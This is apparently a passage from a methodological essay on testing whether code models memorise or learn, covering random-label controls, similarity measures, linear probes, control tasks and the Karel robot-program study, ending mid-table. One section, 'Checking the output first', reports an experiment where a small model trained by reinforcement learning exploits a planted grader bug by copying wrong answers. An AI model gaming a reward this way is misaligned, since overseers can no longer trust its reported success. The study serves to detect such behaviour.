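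A score of 1 means all the hits come first. A random ranking scores about the fraction of pairs that are hits, which depends on the number of groups. For BERT, Klabunde and colleagues used three groups, with 0, 75 and 100 percent random labels. That makes 15 models and 105 pairs, of which 30 are hits, so the chance score is 30/105 = 0.29. For SmolLM2-1.7B, a small general language model, they used only two groups, with 0 and 100 percent random labels. Twenty of the 45 pairs are hits, so the chance score is 0.44.

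The language models learned to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative (SST2), or to judge whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI). ResNet18 learned to recognise photographs in 100 classes. These are the scores for representations from the last hidden layer:

| Measure | ResNet18 | BERT, SST2 | BERT, MNLI | SmolLM2, SST2 | SmolLM2, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
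| Projection-weighted CCA | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.65 | no result | 1.00 |
| Aligned cosine | 0.45 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Difference in concentricity | 0.81 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Chance | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Aligned cosine rotates one set of representations to fit the other as closely as possible, then takes the cosine. Concentricity is the average cosine between each input's representation and the mean of all the representations. It describes a single model, so the comparison uses the difference between two models' values.

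No measure in the table is reliable everywhere. CKA separates the groups perfectly for ResNet18 but only partly for BERT on film reviews, while aligned cosine does the reverse. Projection-weighted CCA, which Morcos and colleagues used to find their result, does no better than chance for BERT on film reviews. If they had studied that model, they might have concluded that random labels made no difference. CKA ranked first for language models over all six tests, and Klabunde and colleagues recommend it for them, but its partial separation for BERT shows that a good overall record does not guarantee that a measure will detect random labels.

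The scores also depend on how a text is reduced to one vector. The BERT figures use the hidden state of a special token that the classifier reads. When Klabunde and colleagues averaged over all tokens instead, projection-weighted CCA fell from 0.65 to 0.35 on MNLI and aligned cosine from 1.00 to 0.80.

A middling score may not mean that the measure is poor, however. The test relies on the assumption that models trained on random labels resemble each other more than they resemble other models, but Morcos and colleagues did not find this. A measure that reproduced the pattern they reported, ranking the ten pairs of true-label models as most similar and all other pairs at random, would score only about 0.60 with three groups. CKA could therefore score 0.59 for BERT and still detect the most important difference.

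The ResNet18 groups had 0, 50 and 75 percent random labels, so every network in them could still learn part of the task. CKA's perfect score on these groups shows that it can detect different amounts of label noise, but not that it can recognise pure memorisation.

SmolLM2 is the closest of these models to a small code model, but its near-perfect scores are less encouraging than they look because of how Klabunde and colleagues made the random labels. For the language models, they drew from five new labels unrelated to the data instead of shuffling the original ones. SmolLM2 gives its answer as the next token, and the comparison used the hidden state from which it predicts that token. The two groups had to produce different words there, so a measure could separate them by output format alone. Shuffling "positive" and "negative" among the reviews would have avoided this.

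SmolLM2 also probably memorised little. Fine-tuning lasted 500 steps of 16 examples each, or 8,000 examples in total. Both datasets are considerably larger, so the model probably saw most of its examples at most once. Klabunde and colleagues left out the groups with partly random labels because they behaved too similarly to be useful. Leaving them out made the test easier than the one for BERT.

The SmolLM2 models also all started from the same pretrained checkpoint, whereas the BERT models started from checkpoints with different seeds. Sharing a checkpoint makes models within a group more alike and could make the groups easier to separate. The shared checkpoint can't be the whole explanation, because the models of ALBERT, a relative of BERT, also shared one and CKA scored only 0.84 and 0.70 on them.

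### What a network learns from random labels

The main objection to the control is that training on random labels may also produce structure that is useful for the task. The control would then contain more than memorisation, and subtracting it from the model trained on true labels would remove some of the task learning too.

Researchers have not always taken this possibility seriously. Ketha and Ramaswamy quote Alain and Bengio, who used linear probes to study the layers of image networks but avoided networks trained on random labels, expecting the measurements to be "entirely meaningless". Ketha and Ramaswamy tried it anyway, with a classifier that needs no gradual training:

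1. Pass the training examples through the network and save the outputs of one layer.
2. For each class, use principal component analysis to find the directions that account for 99 percent of the variation among that class's outputs. These directions span the subspace of the class.
3. Pass a new example through the network and measure the angle between its output at that layer and each subspace.
4. Assign the example to the class with the smallest angle.

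They applied this method to several image networks that had fitted partly or fully random labels. With one exception, the classifier was significantly more accurate on test images than the network itself, at least when it used the best layer. They had built the subspaces from the same corrupted labels used to train the network, so the classifier had no better information than the network. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the largest relative improvement was 119 percent, which would raise an accuracy of 20 percent to about 44 percent.

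Rebuilding the subspaces with the true labels, without changing the network, raised the largest improvement for ResNet-18 to 229 percent. For AlexNet, an older image network, the largest improvement on CIFAR-100 rose from 65 to 338 percent. The later layers had produced wrong answers from representations in which pictures of the same kind still lay close together.

How damaging this result is depends on where the structure came from. At corruption levels below 100 percent, some training labels were still correct, so it would not be surprising if the network learned part of the task while memorising the exceptions. Doshi and colleagues and Liu and Lu saw this in modular addition. The best improvements are also not evidence of what happened at a typical layer or corruption level. Some of the structure may also have survived from the input, since pictures of frogs resemble one another before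 any network processes them. Comparing the network's layers before and after training is the natural way to check this. If the same classifier works as well on the layers before training, then training on random labels neither added structure nor destroyed it.

Attri and Guth cite *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained with Random Labels?* (Maennel et al., 2020) for the observation that statistical regularities in the inputs still influence learning when the labels are random. Their own results suggest that the memorised examples interact to some extent. If a network stored each picture and its label separately, adding pictures should not reduce the number of times it had to see each one. Yet by their fitted curve, a network needed about 59 epochs to memorise 95 percent of 3,125 random labels, but 36 epochs to memorise 95 percent of 50,000.

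This may be partly because an epoch on more data contains more updates. But when the batch size and learning rate were increased with the dataset to keep updates per epoch about the same, random labels on photographs still took fewer epochs to learn in the larger sets. With random pixels, this advantage disappeared in the larger sets. Each setting was run only once, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but the results make it unlikely that a memorising network is just a lookup table.

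Ketha and Ramaswamy also tested the reverse case. They took networks trained on true labels, built the subspaces from random labels, and in some cases could extract a high degree of memorisation. Decoding a property from a layer therefore does not establish that the network uses it, or even that training put it there.

Memorising networks may share useful structure with generalising ones. This does little to weaken the evidence from agreement between seeds, because Morcos and colleagues still found that memorising networks trained from different seeds were less alike in their later layers than generalising ones. But it is a reason not to treat the control as a model that has learned nothing about the task. If the true class is easy to decode from the control, comparing the real model with it underestimates how much the real model learned.

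### From shuffled labels to memorised code

None of these experiments used a code model. Attri and Guth leave open whether their findings extend to memorisation that happens naturally, such as a language model's memory of facts. There are several reasons to think shuffled labels are only a rough substitute for this kind of memorisation.

A code model has no separate labels to shuffle, because nearly every token is an answer to what came before it. One can shuffle the tokens within each function, but this destroys Python's grammar, and the control would have to unlearn much of what it knew from pretraining. It is more sensible to keep the functions whole and exchange their bodies, although this can also go wrong. Suppose the body of a taxi fare function ends up in `parcel_fee`:

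```
def parcel_fee(kg):
    return 3.20 + 1.85 * km
```

The body now refers to `km`, which is not defined in this function. A control model trained on many such functions learns that a function's body need not use the function's argument, and its representations may differ from the real model's for that reason alone. To prevent this, the researcher has to rename the variables after the exchange.

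Exchanging function bodies between names may still not remove the task. If every function in the data computes a fee as a fixed charge plus a rate, the exchange only changes which prices go with which name, and the control model can learn the fee formula as well as the real model can. The exchange works if the data also contains other kinds of function, such as discounts and unit conversions, so that a name normally indicates what kind of body to expect. The control then cannot learn the link between names and kinds of body, so comparing it with the real model tests for learning of that link. The comparison does not test for learning of the parts of the task that all the bodies share.

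Real code also mixes arbitrary parts with predictable ones, like the prices and the formula in `parcel_fee`. A network trained on pictures with random labels memorises an answer for nearly every example, whereas a code model may memorise a few prices, a licence text and some functions that occur in hundreds of copies, and learn general rules from the rest. An average over all the functions can hide this memorisation, so high agreement between seeds doesn't rule it out.

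The starting point also differs. Morcos and colleagues trained their networks from random parameters, so any similarity in the representations had to develop during training. Fine-tuned code models usually start from one checkpoint, so their representations are already similar. If these change little, they will still be similar after fine-tuning, whether the models learned the task or memorised examples. A researcher could reduce this problem by subtracting each input's hidden state before fine-tuning from its hidden state afterwards, and comparing these changes across seeds. The controls would need the same subtraction and comparison, and the earlier experiments do not show how large the difference between the groups would be.

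Shuffled labels are therefore most useful as a reference for the extreme case of memorisation. If several fine-tuned code models agree with each other on held-out functions much more than controls trained on exchanged function bodies do, memorised pairings probably do not explain the agreement. If they agree no more than the controls, they may have memorised their data, but they may also have learned parts of the task that the exchange left intact, or be too small for different seeds to converge on similar representations.

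## Reading task properties from the model before and after training

When models trained from different seeds come to resemble each other, training on the task has probably given them something in common, but the similarity does not show what. A probe, a small classifier trained on a model's hidden states, can test for a particular property, such as the kind of function the model is reading. If a probe predicts the property better after training than before, training may have built the property into the representations or made it easier to read.

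### How to run a probe

Suppose the fine-tuning data contain functions for fees, discounts and unit conversions. The researcher wants to know whether the model has learned to tell from a function's first line which kind of body should follow.

1. Choose a property that the task requires, and label a set of programs with it. Here the labels are "fee", "discount" and "conversion", and the model must not have trained on any of the programs.
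2. Run the programs through the fine-tuned model and save the hidden state at one token from every layer. The colon at the end of the first line is a good choice, because the model has not yet seen the body.
3. Divide the programs into a set for training the probe and a set for testing it, with near-copies on the same side.
4. Train one probe per layer on the first set.
5. Measure each probe's accuracy on the second set.
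6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 on the model as it was before fine-tuning, with the same programs, division and probe settings.

Most researchers use a linear probe. For a property with two values, it computes

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w\cdot h + b)}}$$

where h is the hidden state, p is the predicted probability that the program has the property, and the weights w and the number b are what the probe learns. With three kinds of function, the probe learns one set of weights for each.

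The division in step 3 is easy to get wrong. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) probed coding agents, which are language models that edit a program over many steps, and used several runs of the same task. It kept all runs of a task on one side of the division, because otherwise the probe could have identified the task and output the label it had memorised.

Each model also needs its own probe. If fine-tuning only rotates the hidden states, a probe trained on the original model may fail on the fine-tuned one, even though a new probe could read the property as well as before.

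### What was readable before training

A high probe score after training is weak evidence by itself. In the fee example, the word "fee" in a function's name may reveal the kind of body before the first layer processes it. A probe on the token vectors that enter the first layer measures how well such cues predict the kind of body. The researcher would have to average these vectors over the whole first line, because the vector at the colon is the same for every function.

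A network with random parameters is another useful baseline. It mixes the tokens arbitrarily, but a probe can still recover much of the information about them. For a fine-tuned model, the most relevant baseline is the checkpoint where fine-tuning started, because it already contains everything the model learned in pretraining.

A model can already contain a great deal of information about code before it is trained on the task. Troshin and Chirkova (2022), in *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Codes*, found that pretrained code models contain information about syntactic structure, identifiers and namespaces, but may fail to recognise that two pieces of code do the same thing. A probe for syntax would therefore score high before task training, with little room to improve. A researcher learns more by probing for a property that the task requires and the earlier model mostly lacks.

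### Subtracting the control model's gain

Even a gain over the earlier checkpoint may have nothing to do with the task. Any fine-tuning on short functions could make the words in their names more prominent in the hidden states. The remedy is to run the same two measurements on a control model and subtract its gain:

$$\text{controlled gain} = (A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})$$

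A is the probe's accuracy on the trained model and C its accuracy on the control model. Statisticians call this a difference in differences. With invented numbers, it works like this:

| Model | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the real functions | 62% | 81% | +19 points |
| Control, trained on exchanged bodies | 62% | 74% | +12 points |
| Controlled gain | | | 7 points |

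The control model gained 12 points even though it could not learn which names go with which kind of body. Therefore, only the remaining 7 points of the trained model's gain are evidence that it learned the link.

Both models started from the same checkpoint, so the "before" scores cancel and 81 − 74 gives the same answer. They do not cancel if the two models started from different random parameters. Even when the scores cancel, reporting both changes separately is useful because the control can get worse. If its score had fallen from 62 to 55 percent, the controlled gain would be 26 points, more than the trained model's whole improvement. Seven of those points would reflect damage to the control. Random labels can cause such damage, as they did in Goerttler and Obermayer's pretrained image network.

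The seven-point difference may also be noise. With 500 test functions, the difference between 81 and 74 percent has a standard error of about 2.6 points, treating the two scores as independent. That error reflects only the choice of test functions. If the controlled gain varies by five points between training seeds, comparing a single pair of models is not enough to establish it.

The control also needs the same number of parameter updates. Mehrafarin, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2022), in *On the Importance of Data Size in Probing Fine-tuned Models*, fine-tuned BERT to decide whether two questions mean the same thing, then probed its representations for whether two neighbouring words in a sentence had been swapped. The original BERT scored 83.2 percent in the last layer. The score was 29.1 points lower after five epochs on about 364,000 question pairs, but 5.7 points lower after fine-tuning on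 7,000 pairs.

When both versions received the same number of updates, their scores differed by 0.1 points. The number of updates had therefore caused most of the original difference, and the variety of the examples hardly any. This means that a control that stops training early will tend to change less for reasons unrelated to the task. Since shuffled data take longer to fit, comparing models both at equal steps and at equal loss is as useful for probes as for similarity measures.

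### When the probe does the memorising

A probe learns from examples, so it can memorise them. A linear probe has one weight for each coordinate of the hidden state. To fit n examples exactly, it needs weights that satisfy n equations:

$$w\cdot h_i + b = y_i \qquad \text{for } i = 1,\dots,n$$

If there are at least as many coordinates as examples, and no hidden state is a weighted sum of the others, a solution exists for any labels y. For example, with Gemma 3 1B's 1,152 coordinates, a probe trained on 1,000 functions could fit all the labels even if they were chosen by coin toss.

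The coin-toss probe would do no better than chance on new functions, so only the test score counts. But a probe can also get a good test score by memorising, because the test programs share words with its training programs. If every function with "parcel" in its name computes a fee, the probe can memorise that "parcel" goes with "fee". It then gets new parcel functions right as long as the hidden states encode which words are present.

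Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. They probed for parts of speech, with 45 possible tags such as singular noun or adjective. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and gave the word that tag wherever it occurred. "Parcel" might always count as an adverb, for example. Grammar is no help in predicting such tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. It can still do well on new sentences, because most of their words also occur in the training sentences. The gap between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

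$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Hewitt and Liang tested several probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real tags and 71.2 percent on the random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The more flexible probe gained almost nothing on the real tags but more than 21 points on the random tags.

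Cutting the probe's hidden layer to ten neurons raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training and was then the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably help. Training the probe on fewer sentences helped for parts of speech, presumably because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than thousands of separate words. On the harder task of predicting which word each word depends on grammatically, using fewer sentences reduced real-task accuracy too much.

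Control tasks also matter for before/after comparisons. Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo's two layers with an untrained network that received the same word vectors. These are the linear probe's results, with control accuracy worked out by subtraction:

| Representation | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
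| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

Training raised the accuracy of probes on the second layer by only 0.3 points, but it raised their selectivity by 10.8 points. Hewitt and Liang argue that these probes cannot rely on word identity as much as probes on the untrained network can, so they must use something that training produced.

This is plausible but not certain. Almost the whole rise in selectivity comes from the lower score on random tags. The control task requires the probe to distinguish every word from every other, whereas real tags only require it to recognise groups of similar words. The representations could have lost too much information about word identity for the control task but kept enough to predict real tags.

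*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. But the untrained network in the table already had a selectivity of 20.6 points, so selectivity, like accuracy, needs to be measured before training as well as after.

Other researchers doubt that control tasks measure the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the best model for a control task is a pure memoriser, so the task does not resemble real language, where a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb.

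*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a probe that works by prompting the language model. The probe scored 74.5 percent on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones, which made it the least selective probe in the comparison. The paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. Its explanation is that representations can contain information useful for the control task even when the tags are random. If the hidden states clearly identify each word, a high control score partly reflects the representation.

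*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures description length, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. A long list of memorised words takes more bits than a short rule, so memorisation increases the description length even when accuracy stays the same. The paper reports that, unlike selectivity, this measure does not require a careful choice of probe settings.

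### Choosing a control for code

A control task should match the shortcut that the researcher suspects. In code, an obvious shortcut is the name of a variable or function, so the control could give each name one random label wherever it occurs. Another shortcut is position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would recover the right answer when patched in elsewhere. Early states succeeded more often than late ones, so a probe could score well by recognising a state's position.

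To rule this out, they shuffled the real labels among states at the same position and trained new probes on them. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, where chance is 0.5. All 50 real probes had higher AUROCs than their shuffled counterparts, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so the real probes had found something besides position.

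Shuffling labels without regard to words or positions is a weaker check. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* used it to test whether its probes read an existing signal. Even a flexible probe trained on shuffled labels will score about 50 percent on new programs for a balanced property with two values, because the labels follow no pattern that carries over to those programs. A low score can rule out some errors in how the data was split, but it can't rule out that the real probe relies on variable names.

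A before/after comparison needs both a control task and a control model. The control task changes the labels that the probe learns, which shows how much the probe could memorise. The control model is trained on different data, which shows how much the representations would have changed without the task.

### A hidden rule in user profiles

*An experiment on hidden cognition* reports a probe score with a useful baseline. The researcher gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct prompts with a short user profile and a request to explain a topic such as light. Fine-tuning taught the model to include "surprise" or a related word if the profile satisfied a decision-tree rule, and to leave it out otherwise. For employed men, the rule depended on whether they had a doctorate, and for unemployed men, on whether they were married. For women, it depended on other fields, such as age.

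The researcher trained linear probes on 1,000 prompts and tested them on 500. Half of the prompts satisfied the rule, so chance accuracy was 50 percent. The best probe scored 74 percent before any fine-tuning. The model had not learned the rule, but some fields were correlated with it. The frequencies given for each field imply that guessing from gender alone would be right about 65 percent of the time, and a probe could read gender perfectly.

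After fine-tuning on 100,000 examples, the model followed the rule about 99 percent of the time, and a probe at layer 13 read the rule with 100 percent accuracy. The probe's accuracy was 26 points higher than before fine-tuning. Measuring from chance instead would have put the gain at 50 points.

There was no control model, such as one trained with "surprise" placed at random. This matters less than it usually would, because whether a doctorate counts depends on whether the man is employed, and no weighted sum of the separate fields can reproduce that rule. If training had only made the fields more prominent, a linear probe could not have reached 100 percent, so the model must have combined them.

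The researcher then fine-tuned the model on ordinary explanations only. After about 200 examples, the word had almost disappeared from the answers, but new probes still read the rule with about 90 percent accuracy. After 10,000 examples, probe accuracy averaged about 85 percent. The researcher found these later scores hard to interpret and thought that meaningless made-up fields would have given a cleaner baseline.

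### Variable values and reinforcement learning

In *CODERL+*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025) probed three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct for the values that variables have when a program finishes. The first was the original model. The second had undergone ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several programs for each problem and training makes those that pass the tests more likely. The third was trained with the researchers' own method, CodeRL+, which also gives the model its own failed programs and rewards it for predicting the final values of the variables.

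For each numerical variable, a trained linear probe predicted the final value from the hidden state at the variable's last occurrence in the code. Probes on the CodeRL+ model had the lowest mean squared error in every layer, and their advantage was largest in the middle layers.

The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning serves as a control, because it had the same starting point, problems and settings but no practice predicting variable values. This design is therefore better than a plain before-and-after comparison, though two details weaken it.

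Each model read programs it had written itself, so the inputs differed between models. If CodeRL+ leads a model to write simpler programs, their variables may be easier to predict regardless of what the model has learned about execution.

The data split is also a weakness. Jiang and colleagues put 80 percent of each HumanEval problem's test cases in the probe's training set and 20 percent in its test set, so both sets covered the same problems, probably with very similar programs. The probe could have memorised the values a variable usually takes in each problem. Running one fixed set of programs through all three models, and keeping whole problems out of the probe's training set, would avoid both difficulties.

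There is also evidence from the models' answers on a benchmark for predicting what a function returns for a given input. The original model scored 60.8 percent, the control 66.0 and the CodeRL+ model 85.0, so the CodeRL+ model had clearly become better at predicting what programs do. The probe results are weaker evidence that it also keeps track of values while processing its own code.

The effect may be smaller in small code models. On the same benchmark, CodeRL+ raised Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B's score only from 31.1 to 34.9 percent, and Jiang and colleagues did not probe this model.

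### Properties that fine-tuning removes

Training can also make a property harder to read. *Towards Understanding What State Space Models Learn About Code* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2026) compares two code models of similar size, trained on the same amount of data. RoCoder is a transformer, and CodeSSM is a state-space model, which carries information along the program with learned filters instead of attention. The researchers fine-tuned both on type inference, which means working out, for example, that `kg` in `parcel_fee` is a number.

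The study measured how well the hidden states reflected a program's syntax tree, which shows how its parts fit together, and the flow of data between variables. Instead of training a classifier, it used an algorithm called DirectProbe. DirectProbe groups hidden states with the same label into clusters that do not overlap, then gives a new hidden state the label of the nearest cluster.

Before fine-tuning, CodeSSM captured syntax better than RoCoder. Fine-tuning on type inference reversed this for tokens close together in the syntax tree, where CodeSSM lost information and RoCoder gained some. The loss depended on the task as well as the model, since CodeSSM lost very little when it was fine-tuned instead on finding answers to programming questions.

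DirectProbe has no weights to train, but memorisation is still a problem. When there are fewer examples than coordinates, clusters can usually avoid overlapping no matter how the labels are assigned. The score on held-out examples is therefore still the one that matters, although shared variable names can inflate it, as they can with a trained probe.

A model can discard a property that its new task doesn't require, so the loss alone doesn't show that the model stopped using structure and began to memorise. After long training on question pairs, BERT's last layer gave a probe almost no information about swapped words, yet the model still judged 90.6 percent of the pairs correctly. The evidence from CodeSSM, by contrast, fits the idea that it lost something it needed. It did worse than RoCoder on type inference, and replacing each of its original filters with eight raised its score from 59.2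 to 61.2.

### Checking the output first

A probe may detect a real property without giving the researcher any new information. In one experiment, a researcher used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on additions and subtractions, and planted a bug that made the grader also accept the result of treating every minus as a plus. The model did not find this loophole by itself. The researcher then put the wrong number in the prompt as somebody's earlier answer, added an example of copying it and made the sums longer. Within about five training steps, the model was copying the number every time, and its true accuracy had fallen from 64 percent to zero.

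A linear probe distinguished copied answers from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.998. Comparing the answer with the number in the prompt separated them perfectly, without access to the hidden states. The size of the answer alone gave an AUROC of 0.98, because ignoring minus signs makes the result larger. With shuffled labels the probe scored 0.54, so it probably hadn't only memorised its examples, but it could still have been detecting the size of the answer. Just before the model began its answer, the probe scored 0.565, so it gave almost no advance warning.

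The researcher used one small model with one seed and did not run the probe on the original model. The original might well have scored almost as high on the same texts, since the copied number appears in both the prompt and the answer.

For a code model, the equivalent precaution is to check how well a text search, or running the program, predicts the property. Probes are more useful when the output isn't enough to determine the property, as when two models both write `parcel_fee` correctly but only one has learned how fees work.

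### What a gain leaves open

Even if the controlled gain is large, the probe is selective and no simpler check does as well, the property may already have been in the model before training, in a form the probe could not easily read. In the earlier example with four functions, tripling one coordinate made a distinction more prominent without adding information. A probe with plenty of examples would find the distinction before or after the tripling, but one with few examples or a strong penalty on large weights might find it only after.

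Researchers can check whether fine-tuning mostly made an existing property easier to read by giving the probe more training examples, or a small hidden layer. If it did, the "before" score should catch up with the "after" score. A more flexible probe can also memorise more, so its selectivity needs checking again. The probe could also compute the property itself from the words of the program. Researchers tested this possibility on a small model trained on robot programs by altering what the instructions mean.

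The model may also never use the property. Recovering an answer with an outside probe does not establish that the model's remaining layers can decode it (*From Brewing to Resolution*, 2026). The property may appear too late to affect the output, or in a part of the hidden state that the output does not depend on (*Probes and Validity*). In the experiment with user profiles, the rule remained readable long after it stopped affecting the answers.

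A model can therefore show a gain on held-out programs and still answer from memory. In Du and colleagues' addition model, a probe on the second layer could often have read the correct digit of a sum even when the model then gave a memorised wrong answer. To find out whether a readable property helps produce an answer, a researcher has to change the hidden states and see whether the answer changes.

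## A small model trained on robot programs

Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, tested whether a probe reads the state of a running program from the model's hidden states or computes it from the instructions. To do this, they changed what the instructions mean without changing the programs. They trained their own 350-million-parameter code model from scratch so they could also follow its hidden states throughout training.

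### The robot and the training data

The programs control a robot on an eight-by-eight grid. They are written in Karel, a teaching language from the 1970s, which Jin and Rinard reduced to five instructions. `move` takes the robot one space forward unless an obstacle is in the way, `turnRight` and `turnLeft` turn it on the spot, and `putMarker` and `pickMarker` add or remove a marker on its space. The programs have no loops, conditions or variables, so every instruction runs exactly once.

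Jin and Rinard generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten instructions and ran each on five random grids. Each training example contained the five grids before and after the run, written out space by space, followed by the program. The training data included no grids from the middle of a run. The model trained on about 2.5 billion tokens, or nearly six passes over the data.

In the test, the model wrote a program for each of 10,000 new sets of before-and-after grids. A program counted as correct if it turned all five starting grids in the set into the right final grids. By the end of training, 92.4 percent of the programs were correct, although about half of the test sets came from programs shorter than any in the training data.

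The model had therefore learned to write programs for new grids, but the score does not show how. There are only 15,625 possible sequences of six instructions, and the training data probably contained nearly all of them. The model could have learned the overall change in the robot's position that goes with each sequence without working out the effect of each instruction.

The model does not seem to have memorised the training programs word for word. Even late in training, it was poor at predicting their exact instructions, many of which are pointless, such as a right turn followed by a left turn. In an earlier version of the study, *Evidence of Meaning in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2023), the model wrote programs averaging about 1.6 instructions, compared with about 2.5 in the training data, and 96.4 percent of its programs were correct. Its programs may be shorter partly because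 it always chose the most probable token, but a model that copied its training data would have copied the pointless steps too.

### Three phases of training

For the first half of training, the model's programs were very repetitive, and only about 10 percent were correct. About a fifth of the way through, the model wrote `pickMarker` nine times whatever the grids looked like. The robot hides any markers on its own space, so this program is correct whenever the grids look the same before and after. That probably explains much of the 10 percent.

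Between 50 and 75 percent of the way through training, the programs became much more varied and the share of correct ones rose to 25 percent. In the last quarter, the variety stayed about the same, but the share of correct programs rose to over 90 percent. Jin and Rinard call the three phases babbling, syntax acquisition and semantics acquisition. They based these names on the model's output, so the probes provide a separate test of whether the model acquires semantics in the last phase.

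### What the probes could read

Every 4,000 training steps, Jin and Rinard had the model write programs and saved its hidden states, averaged over all layers, at each instruction. They also ran the unfinished programs and recorded three facts about the robot: the direction it faced, its position relative to its starting space, and whether it faced an obstacle. They trained probes to predict these facts from the hidden states and tested them on programs that the model wrote for the test grids. The probe score is the geometric mean of the three accuracies.

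At the end of training, a linear probe scored 63.2 percent, a probe with one hidden layer 79.1 percent and a probe with two hidden layers 82.3 percent. In the second half of training, the scores rose with the share of correct programs. A straight-line fit explained 90, 89 and 82 percent of the variation for the three probes. But this half has only about nine checkpoints, all from one training run, and any two quantities that rise over the same period will correlate. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that the model needs the robot's state to write correct programs.

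The scores are hard to judge without knowing how accurate a probe would be if it always gave the most common answer. In the random training programs, only one instruction in five is `move`, so after one instruction the robot is still on its starting space at least 80 percent of the time. The linear probe's accuracy on position after one instruction was 85.0 percent. The baseline would be different for the model's own programs, which waste fewer steps, but the comparison shows that a high accuracy can mean little.

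The 2023 version does give a baseline for direction. A linear probe's accuracy started at 25 percent, which is chance for four directions, and improved considerably during training.

Jin and Rinard also trained probes to predict where the robot would be one or two instructions later, before the model had written those instructions. Two instructions ahead, the two-layer probe scored 77.3 percent. Knowing the robot's current state perfectly and guessing that it would not change would score 75.6 percent. The hidden states therefore seem to contain some information about what the model will write next, though part of that information may come from the prompt, because the final grids show where the robot must end up.

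### Changing what the instructions mean

Suppose the model writes `turnRight`, `move`, `turnLeft` for a robot that faces north, with no obstacles nearby. The control works like this:

1. Save the hidden state from which the model chose each instruction.
2. Run the program normally. Train a probe to predict the robot's state after each instruction from the saved hidden state.
3. Give the instructions new meanings. In the "flip" version, `turnRight` and `turnLeft` trade places. In the "adversarial" version, `turnRight` moves the robot forward, `move` turns it left and `turnLeft` turns it right, while `pickMarker` and `putMarker` turn it right and left.
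4. Run the same program again with the new meanings, from the same starting grids.
5. Train a new probe to predict the new states from the old hidden states, and compare its score with the first probe's.

These are the robot's states in the example:

| Instruction | Normal meaning | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| `turnRight` | starting space, facing east | starting space, facing west | one space north, facing north |
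| `move` | one space east, facing east | one space west, facing west | one space north, facing west |
| `turnLeft` | one space east, facing north | one space west, facing north | one space north, facing north |

If the hidden states contain only the starting grids and the instructions, both probes have to learn five meanings and apply them in order, so they should score about the same. If the hidden states contain the robot's actual position, the first probe only has to read it, while the second has to work out from it where the robot would have been under different rules, so the second should do worse. A control task with random labels could not test this, because no set of rules would connect one state to the next.

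These are the scores at the end of training, with drops calculated from unrounded figures:

| Probe | Normal | Flip | Drop | Adversarial | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 5.9 | 53.1 | 10.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 2.3 | 66.7 | 12.4 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 1.7 | 76.1 | 6.2 |

Every probe did worse with the new meanings, and Jin and Rinard conclude that the hidden states contain more than a list of instructions. The size of a drop does not show how much more they contain. With the flip, for example, the robot's path is usually a mirror image of the real one. A probe can easily convert one into the other, so the drop would be small even if the model tracked the robot perfectly.

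The probe with two hidden layers scored highest but provides the weakest evidence. It reached 76.1 percent with adversarial meanings that the model had never encountered, so it could evidently do much of the interpreting or converting itself. In the second half of training, its adversarial drop also had no reliable relation to the share of correct programs, whereas the drops for the other two probes grew as that share rose.

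The control also removed a false positive early in training, when high probe accuracy alone might have suggested that the model was already tracking the robot. The probes scored high because the model wrote only `pickMarker`, so the robot never moved. The flip does not affect `pickMarker`, so the normal and flipped runs were identical and the difference between the probes was close to zero. This difference became clearly positive only later in training.

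This worked only with the flip. In the adversarial version, where `pickMarker` turns the robot, the early differences were erratic and often negative. A researcher should therefore try more than one change of meaning and check that the difference is near zero for a checkpoint that clearly hasn't learned the task.

### States that the model could not look up

The hidden states might also reflect the robot's position because the model memorised it during training. If the training data included the final grid for `turnRight`, `move`, the model could recall that grid after the first two instructions of `turnRight`, `move`, `turnLeft` without computing the robot's position. The 2023 version could not rule this out, because its training data included programs of one to eight instructions.

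In the final version, every training program had at least six instructions. The robot's state after one to five instructions was therefore never the end of a training example with those same instructions. If the probes depended on recall, they should do badly up to the fifth instruction and improve at the sixth. These are their accuracies in percent:

| Instructions run | Final state in training? | Direction, linear | Direction, two layers | Position, linear | Position, two layers |
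|---|---|---|---|---|---|
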